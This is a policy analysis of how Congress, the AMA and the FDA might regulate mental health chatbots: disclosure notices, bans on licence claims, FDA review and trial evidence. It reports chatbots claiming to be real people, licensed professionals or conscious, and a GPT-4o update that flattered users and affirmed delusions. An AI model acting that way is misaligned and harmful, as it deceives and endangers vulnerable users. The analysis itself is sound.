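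A company can reduce false claims of credentials by training the model to deny having any, or by running a second program that checks each reply for such claims before the user sees it. An explicit claim such as "I am a licensed psychologist" is fairly easy to catch, but a mention of "my other patients" or "my years in practice" is harder. One House bill, H.R. 7985, would cover some of these cases by banning output that implies a licence.

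Character.AI warned users of therapist characters that they were not talking to a real person or a licensed professional. But a user could read this warning at the edge of the screen while the character claimed the opposite in the conversation. A distressed user has reason to believe the character, which answers their question directly and seems to know them. The AMA's proposed ban would address this contradiction, which a notice alone leaves in place.

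Warnings within chatbots' replies have become rare. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model was not a doctor. By 2025 the share was under 1%. Models became more accurate over that period, so some of the disclaimers may have been unnecessary, but the decline suggests that companies will not keep them without a rule.

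### Whether a notice changes anything

The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive impairment after a stroke, shows why it matters whether users know they are talking to a machine. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie had repeatedly assured him that it was real and had given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet "her" and died of his injuries. Meta had placed a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. A notice that stayed visible might have helped him or his family, and a chatbot that did not claim to be real would probably have helped more.

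Sewell Setzer, by contrast, knew that the Character.AI chatbot he confided in was not a person, according to The New York Times. The app displayed a reminder above the chat that everything characters said was made up, but he became attached to the chatbot anyway. People have reacted this way since the first chatbot, ELIZA, a therapist program that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966. He recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

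A notice can have a large effect on people who would otherwise assume they were dealing with a human. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied a financial company's sales calls to about 6,200 customers. An undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient employees did, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine. Unlike people who open ChatGPT or Replika, these customers had not chosen to talk to one.

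People who know that an AI wrote a message may still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy and randomly labeled it as written by an AI, labeled it as written by a human expert, or left it unlabeled. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. If the same is true of personal advice, a notice would do little to protect users from sycophancy, because a flattering reply would be about as convincing with the notice as without it.

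Labeling replies as AI-written seems to make them less comforting. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,282 people, in which an AI wrote the sympathetic replies but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. A label could therefore protect a user who is becoming dependent, or deprive a lonely person of some relief. The experiments didn't follow people in distress through weeks of conversation, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

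### When reminders might hurt

In a March 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warned that constantly reminding users that a chatbot is not human may "pose mental health risks, particularly for more vulnerable populations". They note that many users already know this and confide in the chatbot partly because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip. Reminding these users tells them nothing new, and could even encourage them to confide more and so become more attached.

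The reminder could also be painful. Someone who feels that only the chatbot listens to him would be reminded several times a day that nobody is listening. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that in extreme cases the sadness of loving something that is not human could contribute to suicidal thoughts, if the user wants to leave the human world and join the chatbot.

Their argument draws partly on an earlier study in which they and their colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts by people who used Replika for mental health support. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's needs and emotions. This is good evidence that people can know a chatbot is software and still treat it as a partner. But it comes from people who chose to post about their experiences, and the study did not test reminders. The claim that reminders cause distress is plausible but still needs to be tested in an experiment.

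### One notice or many

Lawmakers can require a notice only at the start of a conversation or also as it continues. New York's law on companion chatbots requires a notice at the start, which need not appear more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a reminder every three hours when the company knows that the user is a minor.

Few people would see a three-hour reminder, since even the participants in the four-week ChatGPT study averaged only a few minutes a day. It would mostly reach people who talk to a chatbot for hours at a stretch. They include both the people most at risk of losing touch with reality and the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear the reminder would hurt. The average effect across all users would therefore be a poor measure of whether the rule was a good one.

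The Congressional Research Service points out that users may also stop noticing a repeated label. Research on computer security supports this concern. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people who saw the same warnings over five days. Their attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better. Companies could vary their reminders in the same way, but if reminders do hurt some users, more noticeable ones would presumably hurt them more.

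The content of the notice also matters. Some people who developed delusions while using GPT-4o knew it was an AI but believed it was conscious, as the chatbot had claimed. A notice that they were talking to an AI would not have contradicted that belief.

The evidence therefore best supports a modest rule that would require chatbots to show a notice from the start and keep it on the screen, answer honestly whenever users ask if they are talking to a machine, and never claim to be human or licensed. These measures would help people who are mistaken about what they are talking to and would interrupt few others. Timed reminders have much weaker support, and Congress could ask companies to test them on a random sample of users before requiring them for everyone.

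### The AMA's policy against licensing AI

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence and announced it under the title *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*. In an accompanying article, the AMA says the policy clarifies the boundaries around the technology.

The organisation had been moving towards this position all year. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June the AMA adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports that AMA delegates also asked for a study of how states might license autonomous systems, which left the question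 open. An October framework, which Bruce (2026) covered for Becker's Hospital Review, said that AI must be supported by evidence before it is given clinical authority. Together, these positions suggest that the AMA would let a well-tested system do more, but always under a licensed physician.

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If a state went further and licensed such a system, a chatbot could truthfully call itself licensed, and the ban in the April letters would need an exception. The November policy would avoid the need for an exception by making any chatbot's claim to be licensed false, which is simple for users to understand and for the FTC to enforce.

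The policy has no legal force, because states decide who may practise medicine. It also concerns physicians, but psychologists, counsellors and social workers provide much of the country's talking therapy under separate licences. And a chatbot that never mentions a licence can still tell a user that he has depression and suggest a drug for it.

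## Requiring FDA review before a chatbot diagnoses or treats

The AMA's summaries of its letters differ on whether Congress should bar chatbots from diagnosing and treating mental health conditions outright or only until the FDA has reviewed them. Whyte's wording suggests a conditional ban. In a passage of the letters that Aguilar quotes, he wrote that simple disclaimers "should not be considered sufficient to escape regulatory review". He would have had little reason to insist on review if he wanted Congress to ban every chatbot from diagnosis and treatment. The best reading, which Healthcare Dive shares, is that the ban would apply to each chatbot until the FDA authorised it.

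On this reading, the request is close to existing law, since a company already needs the FDA's permission to sell software intended to treat depression. The main change would be in how the FDA decides which products need permission. That decision now depends on what the company intends the product to do.

### How software becomes a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a medical device is a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, easing, treating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that intended use means the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say, how the product is designed and how they distribute it. If an app scored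 its users on a depression questionnaire and chose therapy exercises based on their scores, the FDA could treat it as a device even if the company denied any medical purpose in the terms of use.

The FDA already has some power to look beyond marketing claims. General-purpose chatbots are harder to assess because the same model can discuss a user's despair and write cover letters, so its design doesn't indicate a specific purpose.

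ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, falls somewhere in between. Users can connect their medical records to it, but OpenAI says it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that ChatGPT Health should come under the FDA anyway, because the FDA can regulate a product if one function has a medical purpose, even if another only supports a healthy lifestyle. That is a fair reading of the law, but the FDA would still have to show that at least one function of ChatGPT Health has a medical purpose, which OpenAI has been careful to disclaim.

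The wellness category rests partly on a 2016 law. Congress excluded software from the device definition if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA goes further in its guidance on general wellness products, which it revised on 6 January 2026. It does not review products that companies intend only for general wellness and that pose little risk to safety. Companies may claim, for example, that these products help people relax, manage stress or sleep better. They may also mention some chronic conditions if doctors generally accept that healthy habits help people live with them, but they may not claim to treat an anxiety disorder.

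The guidance defines low risk mainly in terms of physical products. A product is not low risk if, for example, it pierces the skin or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. A chatbot meets the physical criteria, but the FDA could argue that a conversation with a suicidal person also needs specific controls. The January changes mostly concerned wearable sensors, such as watches that estimate blood pressure, and did not settle when a conversation about distress becomes treatment.

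Some software meets the definition of a device but carries so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One of its examples is an app that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious. The FDA could change this policy without an act of Congress.

### The routes to authorisation

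When the FDA reviews a device, the type of review depends on the device's risk. Premarket notification, or 510(k), is for devices of low to moderate risk. The company must show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one legally on the market, called the predicate. If a device of that risk level is new and has no predicate, the company can make a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a category for the device and usually attaches special controls, such as clinical data, software testing and warnings on the label. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison with an older product.

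The first therapy chatbot would probably take the De Novo route. By late 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, most of them available only on prescription. One of them, the app Rejoyn, gives adults taking antidepressants prewritten exercises and lessons. A chatbot company could name such an app as its predicate, but it would have to show that open-ended conversation raises no different questions of safety, and it seems unlikely to succeed. Once the FDA had authorised one chatbot, later ones could cite it as their predicate under 510(k). The evidence the FDA accepted from the first company would therefore influence what it asked of the others for years.

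That evidence would normally include a randomised trial. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA prefers a comparison group that uses a sham version of the product, without the therapeutic element but otherwise identical. It isn't obvious how to make a sham chatbot. One that chatted pleasantly and avoided therapy might still make people feel better, as companion chatbots do for lonely people in the short term. A useful treatment could then look less effective than it is.

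The FDA has not authorised any mental health chatbot through these routes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, confirmed this in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on 20 November 2026. According to that report, two companies have advertised that their purpose-built chatbots hold an FDA designation that allows faster review for narrow medical uses. The designation does not guarantee authorisation, but a user could easily mistake it for approval. The AMA's transparency requests, as the AMA and the press have summarised them, do not address this kind of claim.

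Companies have good commercial reasons to avoid FDA review. A developer that promises only stress relief can release its chatbot immediately, while one that promises to treat depression must first pay for trials and wait for the FDA's decision. Woebot Health, whose chatbot delivered scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were a large part of the reason. The main commercial benefit of review is access to insurance coverage. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the FDA's advisers that insurers tend to favour prescription products the FDA has cleared and do not yet cover standalone conversational tools.

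Current law thus puts the heaviest burden on developers who say openly that their products treat illness. A test based on what a product does would reduce this unfairness, because a company could no longer avoid the burden by making more modest claims.

### The same reply from three products

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has barely slept for three weeks and feels hopeless. The chatbot replies that this could be depression and suggests that he get up at the same time every day and plan one activity he used to enjoy. Planning enjoyable activities is a standard part of therapy for depression, so the reply contains something like a diagnosis and a treatment. Who has checked the chatbot depends on which one he used.

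| Product | Stated purpose | Who reviews it before release | Must the company report serious harm to the FDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Answering questions on any topic | The company | No |
| Wellness app | Reducing stress and improving sleep | The company, which decides for itself that the wellness policy applies | No |
| Prescribed device | Treating depression in adults | The FDA; a clinician then decides whether it suits the patient | Yes |

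The wellness app has the weakest legal position. It raised the possibility of depression, which goes beyond what its maker says it is for, and the FDA could use such replies as evidence of a medical purpose. But the FDA would first have to find out about the replies, which appear in private conversations. An official reading the app's website would see only a promise of better sleep.

Under the AMA's test, the three products would need the same review because they did the same thing. That is consistent, but it leaves the maker of a general-purpose chatbot with an awkward choice between submitting the whole model to the FDA and training it never to suggest that a user may be ill. Most companies would probably choose the training, and Whyte's June article suggests that he would welcome this result. It would harm people who do not realise they are ill and might have seen a doctor if told.

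Some evidence supports caution about diagnosis, though. Medical Economics describes an April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested 21 language models on 29 standard patient cases. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an adequate list of the other conditions that could explain the symptoms. Newer models may do better, and the study was not specifically about psychiatry. The weakness would still matter for the man who cannot sleep, because thyroid disease, heavy drinking and bipolar disorder can all look like depression, and an antidepressant taken alone can set off mania in someone with bipolar disorder.

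Congress could allow chatbots to mention possible conditions but require FDA review before they diagnose or treat one. A chatbot could tell the man that his symptoms have several possible causes, including depression, and that a doctor can find out which. Without FDA review, it could not tell him that he has depression, recommend a drug or take him through a course of therapy. It could still give the general advice about sleep, which health leaflets also contain. Some conversations would be hard to classify, especially when a user comes back every night and the advice gradually becomes a course of treatment. But this rule would preserve more of the benefit than a ban on naming any condition, and developers could test whether their models follow it.

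### What the FDA's advisers recommended in 2025

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about therapy chatbots on 6 November 2025. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion at the start to products that companies intend for diagnosing or treating mental illness, which excluded broadly available AI tools. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised used generative AI for mental health.

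The FDA used a hypothetical chatbot and patient to make the discussion concrete. The patient has major depressive disorder, is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a therapist, for the patient to use alone at home. The chatbot is limited to adults aged 22 and over who are not already in therapy.

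The committee thought such a product could shorten waits and reach people in places with few therapists. It worried about missed signs of danger, invented or unsafe advice, and overuse. Its members wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly to rule out drug use or a metabolic illness as the cause of the symptoms. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the patient and clinician should agree in advance what to do if the symptoms get worse, and that developers could include a one-tap button to call for more help.

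Members wanted the trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make almost any product look effective. Members also asked developers to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depressive symptoms. They also wanted developers to count how often the chatbot missed a safety problem.

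The FDA then removed the safeguards from its example one at a time. In one version, people with a depression diagnosis could get the chatbot without a prescription. The committee would consider this only for mild depression, with a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis and evidence as strong as for supervised use. In another, the chatbot itself diagnosed depression in people who had never seen a clinician about it. Members thought this was much riskier because a proper diagnosis includes ruling out other illnesses and recognising suicidal thoughts, which they did not think the AI systems of the time could do reliably. They saw the most risk in a version that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness.

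The last version comes closest to how people already use ChatGPT. A user who feels sad and has no diagnosis can ask it what is wrong without anyone having to run a trial first. The committee could not address this directly because of the limits on its agenda.

For patients aged 21 and under, committee members wanted large trials run by specialists, a product built for each age group and continuous supervision by a clinician. They were strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised use by young people. They also worried that poorer children would get chatbots while richer ones got therapists. That worry is reasonable, but some of those children would otherwise get no care at all, and the committee acknowledged the large gaps in access.

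The FDA does not have to follow its advisers, but their answers support the AMA's request for review before a chatbot treats patients and suggest what that review should contain. The answers offer less support for an outright ban, since the advisers were willing to consider a prescribed chatbot for adults if good trials backed it.

### Whether wellness chatbots are low risk

At the same meeting, two public speakers disagreed about the products that the FDA does not review. Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist at Slingshot AI, spoke about Ash, the company's app for stress and relationship problems. He argued that unmet need is driving people towards generative AI, that well-designed wellness products carry little risk, and that existing FDA policy deals with that risk. He asked the committee not to support overly prescriptive new rules.

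Diana Zuckerman, president of the non-profit National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the distinction between wellness and treatment is flawed. She said the two overlap, and a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy will pay attention to warnings. In her view, devices for major depression should require randomised trials and a prescription, and the 510(k) route is unsuitable for mental health chatbots.

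Hull and Zuckerman disagreed mainly about where the risk comes from. Hull considers a product low risk because of what its maker designed it to do and what it tells users about its limits. Zuckerman focuses on the user's state, which the maker does not control. When committee member John Torous asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medicine, Hull said the app repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose and that they must combine it with professional care. This answer is hard to reconcile with his point about unmet need. Many people turn to such apps because they have no professional care, so they would not meet the conditions that make the product low risk.

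Zuckerman has the better argument about the categories. A user does not change apps when his stress turns into depression, and the evidence on disclosure gives little reason to expect that a notice would protect him. But overlap alone does not prove that wellness apps do much harm. If strict rules shut these apps down, some users would go to general-purpose chatbots, which were not built for mental health support. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team developed Therabot and tested it in a randomised trial, warned the committee against prescription-only rules and approvals tied to a single diagnosis, because many patients have several conditions and millions of people already use unregulated models.

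Slingshot and its competitors could help settle the dispute by reporting, from data they already hold, how many users mention suicide, psychosis or severe depression and how the chatbot responds. If such conversations are common, it makes little sense to call the products low risk based on how they are advertised. Hull's case becomes much stronger if they are rare and the chatbot handles them well. The FDA could require companies to report this data as a condition of leaving their wellness chatbots unreviewed.

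### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on generative AI in medical devices of every kind. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, ranks below draft guidance. The FDA proposed no policy change in it and left open whether the ideas would require new legal powers. Congress would have to grant those powers, so the AMA's letters may matter more for them than for the FDA's existing rules.

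The main proposal is to judge risk on two scales. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the first measures how independently a software function acts. It ranges from providing information that does not tell anyone what to do, to directing an action, to acting under supervision or entirely on its own. The second measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

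These scales apply to individual functions rather than whole products, which suits a technology that moves between small talk and therapy. A chatbot explaining what insomnia is would be near the bottom of both scales. The same chatbot would be higher on both if it told a patient to stop taking a medicine, because that directs an action and could have grave consequences. The FDA would therefore need to know what a chatbot does in practice, not just what features were planned.

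The FDA also raised the idea of testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a device's competence would be assessed through benchmarking (scoring it on a standard set of tests) and confirmed in clinical use. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) gave the idea its popular name and reports that the FDA would compare the devices with average clinicians.

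An exam would be faster than a trial, and a developer could repeat it whenever the model changed. But language models have been passing medical exams since 2023, and the harms that led to the AMA's letters came from chatbots agreeing with delusions or keeping lonely people talking, often over weeks, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. A useful exam would have to include very long conversations in which simulated patients push the chatbot towards a bad answer, and check whether it gives one after hundreds of messages.

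Comparing a chatbot with an average clinician also requires care, because a blind spot in a popular model affects every user who raises the subject, while a therapist's blind spot harms some of his own patients. Two systems with the same average score can also fail in very different ways. A chatbot might handle ordinary sadness better than most therapists and still mishandle mania, so the FDA would have to set separate minimum scores for the dangerous cases.

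Many companies build their products on a foundation model, a large general model that they rent from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. One idea in the paper is to let developers file information about such a model with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that a company selling a device built on the model would still have to prove the device safe and effective.

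The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales but asked the FDA not to apply the term "device" to software outside the legal definition. In mental health, that would leave the regulatory status of wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots unchanged. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices. The groups argued that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This position would also protect the groups' members from lawsuits.

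In its reply, the AMA called for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. This fits the conditional reading of the April letters, because review in proportion to risk implies that some products will pass. It also fits most of the other positions in the debate, including the Chamber's. The paper is about products that are already devices, so it mostly doesn't address the harder question of whether a general-purpose chatbot becomes a device once it starts to behave like a therapist.

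### Watching chatbots after release

Review before release can miss serious harms because trials are small. If each user's true chance of serious harm is p, the probability that none of the n users in a trial is seriously harmed is (1 − p)^n. For a trial with 300 users, this probability is still 5% when p is about 1%. A trial of that size with no serious harm therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 people seriously harmed among a million users. The small size of trials supports the AMA's request for monitoring after release as much as anything specific to AI does.

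The law already requires some monitoring of medical devices. A manufacturer must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or within five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent further serious harm. Importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties, while patients, families and clinicians may report voluntarily. Makers of general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps have no such duty as long as their products are not devices, so the AMA's proposal would affect them most.

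Reporting works best when someone can see both the product and the injury. If an insulin pump fails, a nurse may find the patient and the faulty pump together. A chatbot company has the conversation but may never learn that the user died. The family knows of the death but may not be able to open the account, and a clinician may not know that the patient used a chatbot. Mandatory reports would therefore miss many cases unless families could easily notify the company and hospitals routinely asked about chatbot use.

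It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot "contributed to" a suicide. Reporting every death of a user who had mentioned despair would overwhelm the FDA, but companies that waited for proof of cause would report almost nothing. Congress could base the reporting requirement on facts a company can check, such as whether it learns of a user's death or hospital admission within 30 days of a conversation about suicide. Some of the reported deaths would have nothing to do with the chatbot, but investigators could identify those later by reading the full conversations.

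Changes to the product cause a different problem, because the FDA authorises a device based on evidence about a particular version. A company normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To reduce this burden, the FDA accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

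Such a plan suits modest, foreseeable changes. A developer might promise to add new exercises, replay 2,000 test conversations after each update and release the update only if the chatbot missed no more warnings than before. The plan does not suit replacing the foundation model, because nobody can list beforehand everything a new model will do differently. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it but did not foresee how heavily the update would flatter users.

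The timing makes this worse, because a company may need two years to recruit patients, run a trial and obtain a decision, and by then the supplier may have withdrawn the model that the patients used. If the model's developer allows downloads, the company could keep a fixed copy. Its trial would remain valid, but its patients would be left with an older and possibly less safe chatbot. Developers change most chatbots in steps, although some of the debate implies that chatbots learn from users minute by minute. A regulator can therefore at least require a test at each step.

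Speakers at the 2025 meeting disagreed about who should do the testing. Jacobson wanted developers to evaluate their own models continuously while the FDA audits the process. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked the FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers can test a chatbot with simulated patients, including patients in crisis. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible for an understaffed agency to evaluate constantly changing products. Independent access seems the most useful of these proposals, since it requires few FDA resources and does not depend on companies to find faults in their own products.

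The FDA may accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if it can rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already objected to this approach at the 2025 meeting. He said that the FDA too often approves products first and examines the problems later, and that companies might then use the authorisation to defend themselves against claims by people they had harmed. The second concern has some basis in law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law suits over a device's safety, although 510(k) clearance gives much less protection.

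The trade would be acceptable only if monitoring could detect harm quickly, which it can't yet do for chatbots. Congress could improve monitoring by requiring companies to state, with their adverse event reports, how many people used each version of the chatbot and for how long. A jump in reports after an update would then stand out even if nobody could prove what caused any single case, and the company could return to the previous version while it investigated.

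## What clinical trials show about chatbots as treatment

If Congress kept chatbots from treating mental illness, patients would lose whatever benefit chatbots add to their other care, and many would otherwise get no care. Adults with mild or moderate depression would probably lose a modest benefit. Trial results for anxiety are less consistent. Researchers have rarely compared chatbots with established treatments and have hardly tested chatbots on people who are severely ill.

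### The Therabot trial

A team at Dartmouth College has been developing Therabot, a generative chatbot, since 2019. The team first trained it on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but its replies were unsafe or ineffective, according to the FDA's summary of its 2025 advisory meeting. Experts then wrote example conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do.

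*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the first published trial of such a chatbot. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screened them for symptoms of major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 people access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

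After eight weeks, average symptoms had fallen by 51% among Therabot users with depression and by 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Among users at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19%. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. On the PHQ-9 depression scale, which runs from 0 to 27, users with depression improved by an average of 7.9 points, and people on the waiting list improved by 4.2. Access to Therabot therefore accounts for about 3.7 points, a little under half of the users' improvement. On the anxiety and eating-disorder measures, the waiting-list group improved by roughly a third as much as the Therabot users.

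Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the app. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Valley News (2026) that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

The trial tested Therabot under human supervision, with staff reading all the messages in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, for example when Therabot gave medical advice.

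Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, has compared the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial had no group that received therapy from a person, so it cannot support that comparison. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length. Heinz and Jacobson have since founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to market, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

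### Why the comparison group matters

Depression often lifts without treatment, and people tend to join a trial when they feel at their worst. Comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list accounts for both, because the people waiting would improve for the same reasons. But it doesn't account for the effects of hope, attention or writing about one's feelings every day. People told to wait may also be disappointed, or put off looking for other help until their turn comes. And participants usually rate their own symptoms, knowing which group they are in. These limitations can make a chatbot look more effective than it is.

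An active control gives the comparison group something plausible to do. Comparison with an ordinary chatbot tests whether the therapeutic design adds anything to conversation, and comparison with a therapist tests whether the chatbot could replace one. A waiting list is still a reasonable control for estimating how much someone without access to care would gain, though the estimate will probably be too high.

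Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers often convert their results to a common scale. They divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary:

d = (average score without the chatbot − average score with it) / standard deviation

Here, a positive effect size (d) means fewer symptoms with the chatbot. If d is 0.4 and scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user has fewer symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

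A chatbot's measured benefit can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an October 2026 review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44 compared with waiting lists and other weak controls. Two other trials found no reliable advantage for MYLO, a scripted self-help program, over a version of ELIZA, the therapist program from 1966. The estimate for depression was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable advantage for either program, so these trials do not show that therapeutic design is useless.

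### Scripted and generative chatbots

Much of the older evidence comes from scripted chatbots such as Woebot, which sent messages that staff had written in advance. The first Woebot trial randomly assigned 70 students to use the chatbot for two weeks or to read information about depression (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that Woebot reduced depression by about 0.44 standard deviations more than the reading did but made no clear difference to anxiety.

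Later reviews found similar effects on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, from November 2026, found an effect size of 0.40 across ten studies with 1,301 participants, but only 0.03 for anxiety across eight studies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reports 0.35 for overall distress across 21 studies of adolescents and young adults. A statistical test suggested that some studies with weaker results may be unpublished, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimate.

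These averages provide little evidence about how safe generative chatbots are. A scripted chatbot can misunderstand a suicidal message, but it can't invent dangerous advice or elaborate on a user's delusion. A generative chatbot can respond to the details of someone's life, but nobody checks its replies before the user sees them. The benefits may differ too, since people might talk longer to a chatbot that seems to understand them.

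Woebot left the consumer market for reasons other than a failed trial. Its founder, Alison Darcy, cited the burden of FDA review and the rise of language models, which had advanced faster than the FDA's rules for them. Users lost a chatbot that had some trial evidence, while many untested and more fluent ones remained available.

### Newer trials of generative chatbots

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial that assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. ChatMind, a purpose-built chatbot, guides users towards small practical steps, while the ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them. Compared with the group that had no chatbot, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences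 were smaller than the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest meaningful change. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety or well-being.

The similar results suggest that a person with mild symptoms may get much of the benefit from an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. If so, a strict ban on treatment could also deprive users of general-purpose chatbots of some benefit. But the trial was too small to show that the two products are equally good, and more than a third of the participants did not complete the final survey. The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, the model involved in most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, so it could help the average user and still badly harm a few.

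*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), by contrast, reports a pilot trial in which GPT-4 reduced anxiety and depression more when instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma than when given no special instructions. The trial had only 60 participants, all Afghan women, across three groups, so a few unusual cases could have produced much of the difference.

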